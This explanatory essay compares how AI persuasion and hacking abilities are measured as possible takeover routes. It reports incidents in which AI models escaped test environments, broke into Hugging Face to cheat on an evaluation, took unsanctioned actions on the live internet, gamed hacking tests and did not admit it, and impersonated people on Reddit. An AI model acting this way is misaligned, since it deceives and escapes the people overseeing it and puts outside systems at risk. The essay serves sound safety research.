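# Why AI persuasion, hacking and bioweapon capabilities are hard to compare on one scale

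## What is being compared, and what a common scale would have to do

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI have long asked whether such a system could take power from people and keep it, and three possible methods come up repeatedly. The system might persuade people to hand over power or act on its behalf. It might hack into the computers that run banks, power grids and armies. Or it might make or obtain weapons, especially biological ones, and kill or threaten so many people that nobody could stop it. Each of these is a takeover route, meaning the main way an AI system would gain decisive power against human wishes.

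Much of the argument is about which route will become feasible first. Governments and AI companies could use the answer to decide what to guard first. One way to find out is to compare how advanced the three abilities are, but this is hard because researchers measure each one differently. They measure persuasion by how far people's stated opinions move, hacking by the tasks a model completes, and bioweapon capability by test scores and by how much AI improves people's work. It is not obvious how to convert any one of these measures into another.

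### A prediction about persuasion

On October 25, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to strange outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, a web page that invites visitors to imagine such a world, reproduces the post. In *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, Lee (2023) reported it for Fox News as a warning. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), part of the literature on AI takeover, quotes it in a footnote next to a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, that a superintelligent system could be "super persuasive".

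Altman's sentence is narrower than the claims around it suggest. It predicts superhuman persuasion before superhuman general intelligence and doesn't mention hacking or weapons. It also compares AI with human performance, and an AI could out-argue every human alive but still be unable to talk its way into power. To get from the post to a claim about takeover, one must also assume that persuasion this good would be enough and that no other route to takeover would be available sooner.

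Others have tried to fill in those steps. *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that persuasion would be enough, since an AI could back several ambitious people as its proxies or win over the head of an AI company. One reader replied that superhuman programming should arrive long before superhuman persuasion, because persuading others has helped humans to reproduce for so long that evolution has probably made people very good at it already. The same reader then doubted this guess, since language models are already somewhat persuasive. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that cyber threats are becoming real faster than threats in other fields, because the whole operation happens on computers and because AI training favours skills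 that are easy to check.

These people may not disagree, because Altman and the LessWrong reader were talking about skill relative to humans, while CSIS was talking about real-world threats.

### Ability, score, risk and takeover threshold

An ability is what a system can do across all the circumstances in which it might try, including untested ones, whereas a test score is the number that one procedure yields on one occasion. As CSIS points out, a model's performance varies with the prompt, the tools, the time available and the user's skill, so its score can rise while the model stays the same. And once a model gets everything right on a test, its score cannot rise any further, even if its ability grows. The gap between score and ability is especially wide for dangerous abilities, because testers cannot let a model release a pathogen or bring down a government. They must instead measure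 a proxy, a safe or inexpensive substitute for the ability of interest.

Risk to society depends not only on an AI system's ability but also on who has access to it, how many of those people mean harm, what defences they face, and how much harm a success would do. AI can already produce propaganda in bulk, to take an example from CSIS, but political influence also requires an audience and a presence on the platforms that audience uses. Even if the model stays the same, risk can rise because more people gain access to it, or fall because defenders use it to repair their software.

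The takeover threshold is the level of an ability at which a takeover route would probably succeed. CSIS describes thresholds in general as gates, where a gate is the point beyond which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. The actor reaches the gate by a ladder whose rungs are money, expertise, materials and access, and AI can add missing rungs. The gate's height measures how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it is. This distinction matters a great deal for takeover. An AI that helps thousands of fraudsters does serious harm without bringing any AI closer to power, and a system that caused a pandemic that killed millions would not necessarily end up in charge of anything.

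Nobody has located the takeover threshold for any of the three routes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts do not agree on which capabilities, at what levels, would together let an AI escape human control. The report also lists as a condition that people deploy the system somewhere that gives it the access and opportunity to cause harm, which no model can bring about by itself. The threshold therefore depends partly on the world around the AI and can move when that world changes.

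A test score does not show how close an AI is to that threshold. TakeOverBench, a website made by the campaign group PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, tracks benchmark results as progress towards four takeover scenarios. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* presents the site as a way to see how far off a takeover is. The page for one scenario, *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*, claims that takeovers of this kind become possible once AIs have the capabilities it lists. That may be true, but the top score on a benchmark depends on how hard its makers were able to make the questions, and there is no reason to expect a takeover to become feasible at that score.

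The site's scenario for weapons of mass destruction includes hacking among the abilities involved. To take over other people's weapons, an AI may have to break into the systems that control them. So a route is different from an ability, even when the two share a name, and the weapons route might not be feasible until AI gets better at hacking.

A policy threshold is the level of an ability at which a company or a law requires extra safeguards. Companies and lawmakers have good reason to set it well below the level that could lead to disaster, so the fact that a model has crossed a policy threshold for hacking doesn't show that it could seize power.

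### Who is acting

Most tests of dangerous capabilities address misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm and AI helps. Carnegie Endowment (2024), for instance, proposed tripwires, which are capabilities whose appearance would signal serious danger. One is the ability to coach someone without expertise through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic power. Another is the ability to make professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective. In both cases a person is in charge, and the natural measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it.

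A takeover by the AI itself is a different case. The would-be terrorist in a misuse scenario already has hands, a bank account and somewhere to work. An AI acting alone would have to get these things by paying, deceiving or coercing somebody. It would also have advantages that no terrorist has, such as being able to run as thousands of copies at once. An uplift score, whether low or high, therefore does not establish how much an AI could do on its own.

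Motive also matters to the comparison. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes capabilities that could undermine human control from propensities, meaning how often and why AI systems use those capabilities against their developers' preferences. A misuse test can ignore propensity because the malicious human supplies the motive, but a forecast of AI takeover has to account for it.

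Hacking tests come closest to showing an AI acting for itself, because the model often works through a simulated network without help, though still at a tester's request. According to CSIS's account of a disclosure by OpenAI, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. Nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face, so the incident is better evidence about autonomous action than any score. It is still weak evidence about takeover, because the models were trying to get a better result on a test.

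Broad surveys of AI risk tend not to distinguish misuse from autonomous action. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on 272 experts, puts persuasion, cyber-offence and weapons development into a single category, whether the harm comes from malicious people, misaligned AI or a system failure. This is reasonable for ranking society's worries, but it doesn't help rank takeover routes, because that ranking depends on what the AI could do by itself.

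Altman has since described a case that fits neither heading. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, recorded in October 2025, he said that most people who think about AI safety picture either a bad person using AI or a misaligned AI that takes over on purpose. He found it scarier that the whole world might talk to one model that subtly convinces everyone of something by accident. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. Such an accident would involve no attempt and no moment of success, and it is hard to see how to define a takeover threshold for it.

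### Three kinds of scale

People have long disagreed about whether particular numbers measure anything. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and its members did not change their views. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed a way to resolve the dispute. He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and argued that different rules produce different kinds of scale. One can identify the kind of scale by how much the numbers can be changed without making them less useful.

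An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. On the Mohs scale, talc is 1, quartz is 7 and diamond is 10, and a mineral with a higher number scratches one with a lower number. The numbers 1, 50 and 51 would work just as well, because applying any increasing function to the scale keeps the order the same. We can therefore tell from the scale that diamond is harder than quartz, but not by how much, and an average of such numbers means little.

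An interval scale also has equal steps. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, and the two rises are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. The permitted conversions have the form x′ = ax + b, where a is positive. Here, a is 1.8 and b is 32. The zero point is a convention, so 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit, the ratio of the same two temperatures is 68 to 50, or 1.36.

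A ratio scale has a true zero, and the only permitted change is multiplication by a positive constant, x′ = ax. Length is measured on a ratio scale, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank whether we measure them in metres or feet. Counts of deaths and hours of work are also on ratio scales. Calendar dates form an interval scale, but the time between two dates is on a ratio scale.

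Statisticians have long had reservations about this scheme, and Velleman and Wilkinson's *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* objects to using it as a guide to data analysis. But it works well enough for deciding which claims a number can support. A company that labels danger levels High and Critical has an ordinal scale, on which Critical is worse than High by some unknown amount. Calling one ability "twice as dangerous" as another requires a ratio scale. The claim that hacking improved more this year than persuasion did requires a scale with equal steps, which must be the same for both abilities.

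Even a good scale for each ability would not guarantee that last condition. Length and weight both have true zeros and equal units, but it makes no sense to ask whether three metres is more than three hundred kilograms.

### No shared unit, or no ranking

Philosophers of value distinguish incommensurability from incomparability, which people easily confuse. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls two values incommensurable when no unit measures both. Two things are incomparable when neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive relation holds between them. Incommensurable values can still be comparable, because things can be ranked without stating the distance between them. Chang also allows for imprecise units, which give that distance only as a rough range.

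The oldest example comes from geometry. Greek mathematicians discovered that no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side of a square and its diagonal, and they had no irrational numbers to express the relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) observes that the diagonal is still plainly longer. Chang adds that this was never a true case of incommensurability, because the real numbers later provided a single scale for both lengths. Two things that seem to have no common unit may therefore have one that nobody has found yet.

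Philosophers use "incommensurable" in different ways. Since its 2025 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has applied it to pairs in which neither item is better and the two are not equally good, a much stronger condition than lacking a common unit. Chang's vocabulary suits a discussion of abilities better because it keeps a word for the weaker condition.

Chang also holds that every comparison must be made in some respect. One stick can be greater than another in length or mass, but it can't simply be greater. "AI is better at hacking than at persuasion" likewise doesn't specify a respect. The speaker might mean that AI is better at hacking relative to human professionals, that its hacking is more harmful, or that its hacking is nearer to the takeover threshold, and whether the claim is true could depend on which is meant.

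A claim about which takeover route comes first does specify what it compares, which is time. Suppose a builder measures progress on a tower in metres of height, and a shipyard measures progress on a ship in kilograms of steel. Metres can't be converted into kilograms, but we can still tell which project will be finished first from the planned height and weight and the pace of the work, because both completion dates fall on the same calendar.

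A common scale would have to apply to all three AI abilities, and a step on it would have to mean the same thing for persuasion as for hacking or for help with a biological weapon. To bear on takeover, it would also have to measure how close each ability is to the threshold for takeover, which test scores may not do. Do the three abilities share any unit, even a rough one? And does someone who says that one route to takeover will open before the others need a shared unit, or is it enough to know each route's finishing point and pace?

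## How AI persuasion is measured

Researchers measure how persuasive an AI is by asking people for their opinions before and after they talk to it. They usually report an attitude shift, which is the change in people's stated agreement relative to a control group, in percentage points.

### The standard experiment

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Three of the experiments measured attitudes, and the fourth measured donations to charity. The team, most of whom work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, released the work in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey.

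In the attitude experiments, each person first rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy. The rating was the average of three answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned the person to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a control conversation with ChatGPT-4o about something neutral. The persuasive text conversations typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Afterwards, they rated the same position again.

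Researchers include a control conversation because people's answers drift even when nobody tries to persuade them. Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 54 among people who talk to the persuasive AI, and from 40 to 41 in the control group. The attitude shift is then 14 − 1, or 13 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so the researchers can attribute the difference to the persuasive conversation.

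In practice they estimate the shift with a regression. Leaving out some terms, it is

rating after = a + b × rating before + issue + condition

Here b measures how closely people's second ratings follow their first, and the "issue" term adjusts for some positions being easier to argue than others. The "condition" term is the attitude shift for a given kind of persuader, and is zero for the control. The full version also adjusts for differences between individuals and for how many conversations a person has already had.

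A 13-point shift means that the average rating moved 13 points on a 0-to-100 scale, not that 13% of people changed their minds.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. They started with randomly chosen crowd workers, then held a four-round persuasion tournament for 1,154 others and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. The fourth group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who typically had about 10,000 canvassing conversations behind them. The best performers in the last three groups could win up to £1,000.

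The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by providing information. They beat every group. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Their attitude shift | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
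| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then invited the debaters back, and 43 came. A coaching tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After about eight hours with it, they shifted attitudes by 9.7 points, the best human result in the study. But their improvement was small enough to be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

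In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, the gap between it and the coached debaters closed. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The likely explanation is that the AI can say more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without limits and about 12 with them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in attitude shift. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, and participants were bad at noticing which claims were false.

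By this measure, the superhuman persuasion that Altman predicted already exists, at least in typed conversations with strangers. But an AI that wins because it writes quickly is far less capable than one that could persuade anyone of anything. The experiment's rules may also have added to the AI's advantage, because human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, both of which they could do in a real campaign.

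### How long the shift lasts

In September 2026, five to ten months after the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted all the participants again, and 2,782 people from the attitude experiments rated their positions once more. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

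Any surviving effect is informative, because earlier follow-ups of AI persuasion had stopped at two months. The best-known one tested DebunkBot, a chatbot that reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the journal has since issued an expression of concern about inconsistencies in the data, though the researchers say a reanalysis supports their findings. People talked out of a conspiracy theory may also stay persuaded for longer than people whose opinion on a policy has shifted, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

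Hackenburg and colleagues argue that participants' desire to please the researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't apply to the other 11, some of which could have come from participants being polite.

Which figure matters more depends on the persuader's goal. An AI trying to get someone to share a password only has to be convincing for a few minutes. The 1.9 figure is more relevant to building a political movement, which needs people who still agree with it the next year.

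### What an average shift leaves out

Someone who starts at 95 on a scale that ends at 100 can move up only 5 points, however good the argument. In the attitude experiments, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the position (at the 25th percentile) and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable (at the 75th). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that having less room to move may partly explain the difference. A persuader's score therefore depends partly on which people and positions the researchers choose.

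Averaging also treats every step on the scale as equal, which requires what Stevens called an interval scale. Ratings of agreement probably don't work this way. A 10-point rise from 45 to 55 takes a person from mild opposition to mild support, while the same rise from 85 makes a supporter only slightly more supportive.

The average doesn't show who moved, either. A 13-point shift could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that a quarter of people moved by 52 and the rest didn't move. The second outcome would be much more useful to an AI trying to gain a few devoted followers. Hackenburg and colleagues partly address this by reporting that, among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

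The size of a shift in opinion can be hard to interpret. A British study of 19 models and more than 42,000 people found an average shift of about 10 points. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) compares this to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

Persuasion can also be measured by people's actions rather than their opinions, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their fourth experiment. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another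 £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on the second donation.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) says the donation result is overstated because decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble real donations. The money was also a bonus that people had just received for taking part. The experiment still shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond what people say about themselves, but it can't show whether people would do something that made them lose their savings or their job.

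Another omission, repeated exposure, could matter more than any of these. Many people talk to a chatbot every day, and if each conversation produced a lasting shift of a point or two, the total could become large. It could also level off quickly once a person has heard the main arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research.

These experiments also left out the rival who, in politics, would usually argue back after the AI had finished. If both sides use equally persuasive systems, their effects might largely cancel out, and measuring one persuader alone would be of little use in predicting the result.

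### Manipulation, and what researchers may do to people

So far the AI has persuaded mostly by supplying information. An AI seeking power could also manipulate people, which means bypassing their reasoning instead of appealing to it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

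Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided money between two investments or chose between two food supplements. About a third then talked to a model with a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Another third talked to a model that also had a hidden goal, but the researchers didn't instruct it to use these tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. The rest read one-sided information cards. Afterwards, the participants stated their opinions again and chose whether to commit further, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

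The results varied widely by subject. Both versions of the model beat the cards at changing people's investment choices and getting them to put money on those choices. They also beat the cards at changing views on policy, but not at getting people to donate to a cause. The AI did worst on supplements, where the version without manipulative instructions was less effective than the cards at strengthening opinions people already held. Results from India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on most measures.

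In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% without the instruction. Yet on most measures the instruction didn't make the model significantly more successful. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged some other group. These last two findings are only correlations. The model may, for example, have appealed to fear when a person was already resisting.

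Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after talking to the AI with the odds after reading the cards (for example, the odds of switching sides). Hackenburg and colleagues report points on a scale, compared with a neutral chat. There is no simple way to convert one into the other, so even persuasion studies lack a common unit.

The DeepMind researchers designed their study so that the stakes were harmless. They invented the investment funds, supplements and charities, and the bonuses were worth a few dollars at most. At the end, participants watched a video explaining the deceptions and took a quiz to check that they had understood. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible.

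Other researchers let the AI lie but follow similar rules. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the researchers told the model that it could lie, and that participants had signed a waiver and would learn the correct answers afterwards. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants likewise learned at the end whether their persuader had been human and which answers were right.

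These rules protect people but limit what researchers can learn from the experiments. Volunteers who have signed a consent form may be more trusting or more alert than other people. A researcher who corrects a lie at the end of the session can't learn whether the person would still have believed it a year later. Ethics committees are also very unlikely to approve blackmail, threats against someone's family or a fake romance lasting six months, all of which human criminals use.

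### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, without asking for consent. People post an opinion there, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. The researchers posted AI-written replies from ordinary-looking accounts.

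*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, argues that studies of paid volunteers can't show how persuasion works in real life, because the volunteers know they are being watched. On Reddit, 17% of the AI's replies earned a delta, which a user awards to a reply that changed their view. The share was 18% when another AI first worked out the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from old posts, and 9% for a version trained to imitate the forum's successful comments. About 3% of human replies earned a delta.

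This advantage looks larger than any found in the laboratory, but the comparison favours the AI. The researchers generated 16 drafts for each reply and had another model pick the best, while the human figure includes hastily written comments. They replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded posts that people later deleted. Members also give up nothing by awarding a delta, and they come to the forum to hear opposing views.

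The AI's accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit let the forum's moderators release them. The AI claimed an identity for itself in 43% of these comments and appealed to personal experience, which it could not have had, in 65%. Public accounts of the Reddit experiment indicate that the researchers had told the AI not to prioritise ethics.

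The data can't show how much these lies helped, because the researchers didn't test an honest version and the released comments aren't labeled by model or condition.

The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and the reaction was furious. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics" she had seen. The researchers' university at first defended the project as important and low-risk, but it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, a commentary in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, says that the ethics board had originally approved arguments based on values and that the researchers went further. The researchers' university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had recommended changes but that the committee's decisions weren't legally binding (*Reddit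 issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*).

Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised and said they wouldn't publish the results. So one of the most realistic measurements of AI persuasion remains an unpublished draft, and no one can properly repeat the study.

### Persuasion outside the laboratory

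Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found very few signs that AI affected the American midterm elections of November 2026, although it should be affecting elections by now if it is better at changing minds than champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending, yet they lost badly and did worse than the polls had predicted. Foreign influence operations have also had little success. None of the five operations described in OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT had gained a real audience.

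The election result is weak evidence by itself, because many things decide an election and an advertisement differs from a conversation. A campaign that used chatbots to text voters provides more telling evidence, since only 1.7% of them replied. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, as in the laboratory, the average across all the voters contacted would have risen by only about 0.2 points.

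Other evidence also suggests that few people want these conversations. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports that 73 out of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, paid participants about £12 an hour and excluded those who failed a check that they were engaging with the task.

Political scientists usually treat persuasion as two steps, in which people must first receive a message and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for both steps when they compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Simon reports their estimate that AI costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving is useful for a campaign, but far smaller than the near-zero cost of generating text would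 suggest. Simon concludes that getting people's attention is the hard part.

The standard experiment therefore probably overestimates what AI can do in mass persuasion. Linch agrees that AI's influence in the world looks smaller than the experiments imply, but thinks they may also miss some of what the models can do. The Zurich study was unethical, but Linch considers it more realistic than most because an AI trying to take over wouldn't observe research ethics either. Linch notes that the AI did better on the real forum than GPT-4o had in OpenAI's own test with similar arguments. However, the Zurich team used several models and chose the best of many drafts, so its disregard for research ethics may not explain the better result.

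There is some reason to take this reply seriously. According to the researchers' draft, nobody on the forum in the Zurich experiment raised the suspicion that an AI had written the comments. Successful influence operations may also go undetected, and OpenAI can report only the ones it catches. The blind experiments may also have underestimated AI persuasion. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants argued with a language model that some of them believed was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more. However, DeepMind found that instructions to manipulate usually made little difference, although that study tested only short, low-stakes conversations.

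An AI seeking power might need to persuade only one engineer to copy a file, or the head of an AI company to trust its advice, rather than the public. None of these experiments resembles that situation. The engineer or executive would have more to lose than a survey participant and could ask colleagues for advice, while the AI could spend months on a single target and offer something in return. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find an action that benefits both them and the persuader, and that AI could become superhumanly good at this without deception. In the standard experiment, the AI can offer only arguments about a policy somebody else has chosen. An average shift among thousands of strangers, whether 12.9 points or 1.9, can't be used to estimate the probability that a particular person would accept an offer from an AI.

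## How AI hacking ability is measured

A hacking test ends when the AI either gets into the protected computer or runs out of time, whereas a persuasion experiment ends with a questionnaire. Researchers use two main kinds of hacking test. In a single-exercise challenge, the AI has to find and use a weakness in one isolated system. In a cyber range, a simulated computer network, it has to carry out a whole intrusion, moving from machine to machine. Many of the public results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation.

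### Single challenges

One way to measure AI hacking ability is with exercises that security professionals call capture-the-flag challenges. The "flag" is a piece of text hidden in a vulnerable system, and anyone who produces it has presumably broken in. A model gets several attempts at each challenge, and its score is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

AISI sorts its hacking challenges by how much experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) used 70 challenges from a set of 96. Of those 70, 18 suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 require roughly one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten.

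No model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's new model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert challenges. The Decoder reported a later comparison in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error.

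These challenges test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion needs many skills in the right order. The security company Irregular reports in *CyScenarioBench* that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes.

### Cyber ranges

"The Last Ones", a test range built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI reports the average number of steps a model completes and the number of runs in which it completes all 32.

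Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. In April 2026, it did so in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The table also includes the full-chain results AISI has reported since then.

| Range | Model | Reported | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
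| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

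GPT-5.5 appears twice because AISI published two figures. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported the first, which comes from the original test results that AISI released on April 30. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives the second and doesn't explain the change. The difference hardly matters, because ten runs are too few to distinguish the two figures. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 56% for 2 successes in 10 runs and about 7% to 65% for 3.

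Full-chain success can also jump suddenly when a model has improved only a little. Suppose that a model has the same probability p of completing each of the 32 steps, and that it has to stop at its first failure. Its probability of finishing is then

p³²

A model that gets 90% of steps right would finish only about 3% of its runs. It would need to get 96.3% right to finish 30% of runs and 98.4% right to finish 60%, so improving by about two percentage points per step doubles the share of runs it finishes. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry them. But they suggest why a model might finish no runs until shortly before it finishes most of them.

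Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes "Cooling Tower" as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the part of the network that contains ordinary computers, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

"Zero Energy" is much harder. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the model has to gain administrative control of the research part of the network. The builders of earlier ranges planted weaknesses for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the builders of Zero Energy planted no route, so the models had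 to find one that the builders didn't know about.

*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, after an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

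### Why researchers trust these results more

An intrusion succeeds if the model gains control of the target, so nobody has to judge the result, whereas a measured attitude shift depends on how people use a 100-point scale. Researchers can also reset a cyber range and give every model the same problem, which they can't do with a participant who has already heard the arguments. A range covers a long operation, from early exploration to the final goal, while the usual persuasion experiment covers one conversation.

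The largest advantage of hacking tests may be that the model can carry out an actual attack, because researchers can simulate a company for it to take over. They can't let an AI talk somebody out of their savings, so persuasion tests have to use a proxy that is further from the harmful act.

Keeping these tests objective and harmless takes some work, though. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating tried to cheat, for instance by going outside the limits of the exercise. A model that does this can appear to have solved a hard problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. The Decoder gives cheating rates for five models, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI also found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, so someone has to check how a model solved a problem before counting it as a success.

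Tests of hacking ability can put real systems at risk. In July 2026, AISI gave AI agents open internet access during a test because a human attacker would have it, and the agents targeted real people and organisations. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI as counting 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. None of these actions succeeded, and AISI knows of no harm. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test the same month. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems in security evaluations that summer.

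### What the ranges leave out

"The Last Ones" has no defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. "Zero Energy" improves on this by running automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching the network or responding to the attack (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given a security team a long time to notice it.

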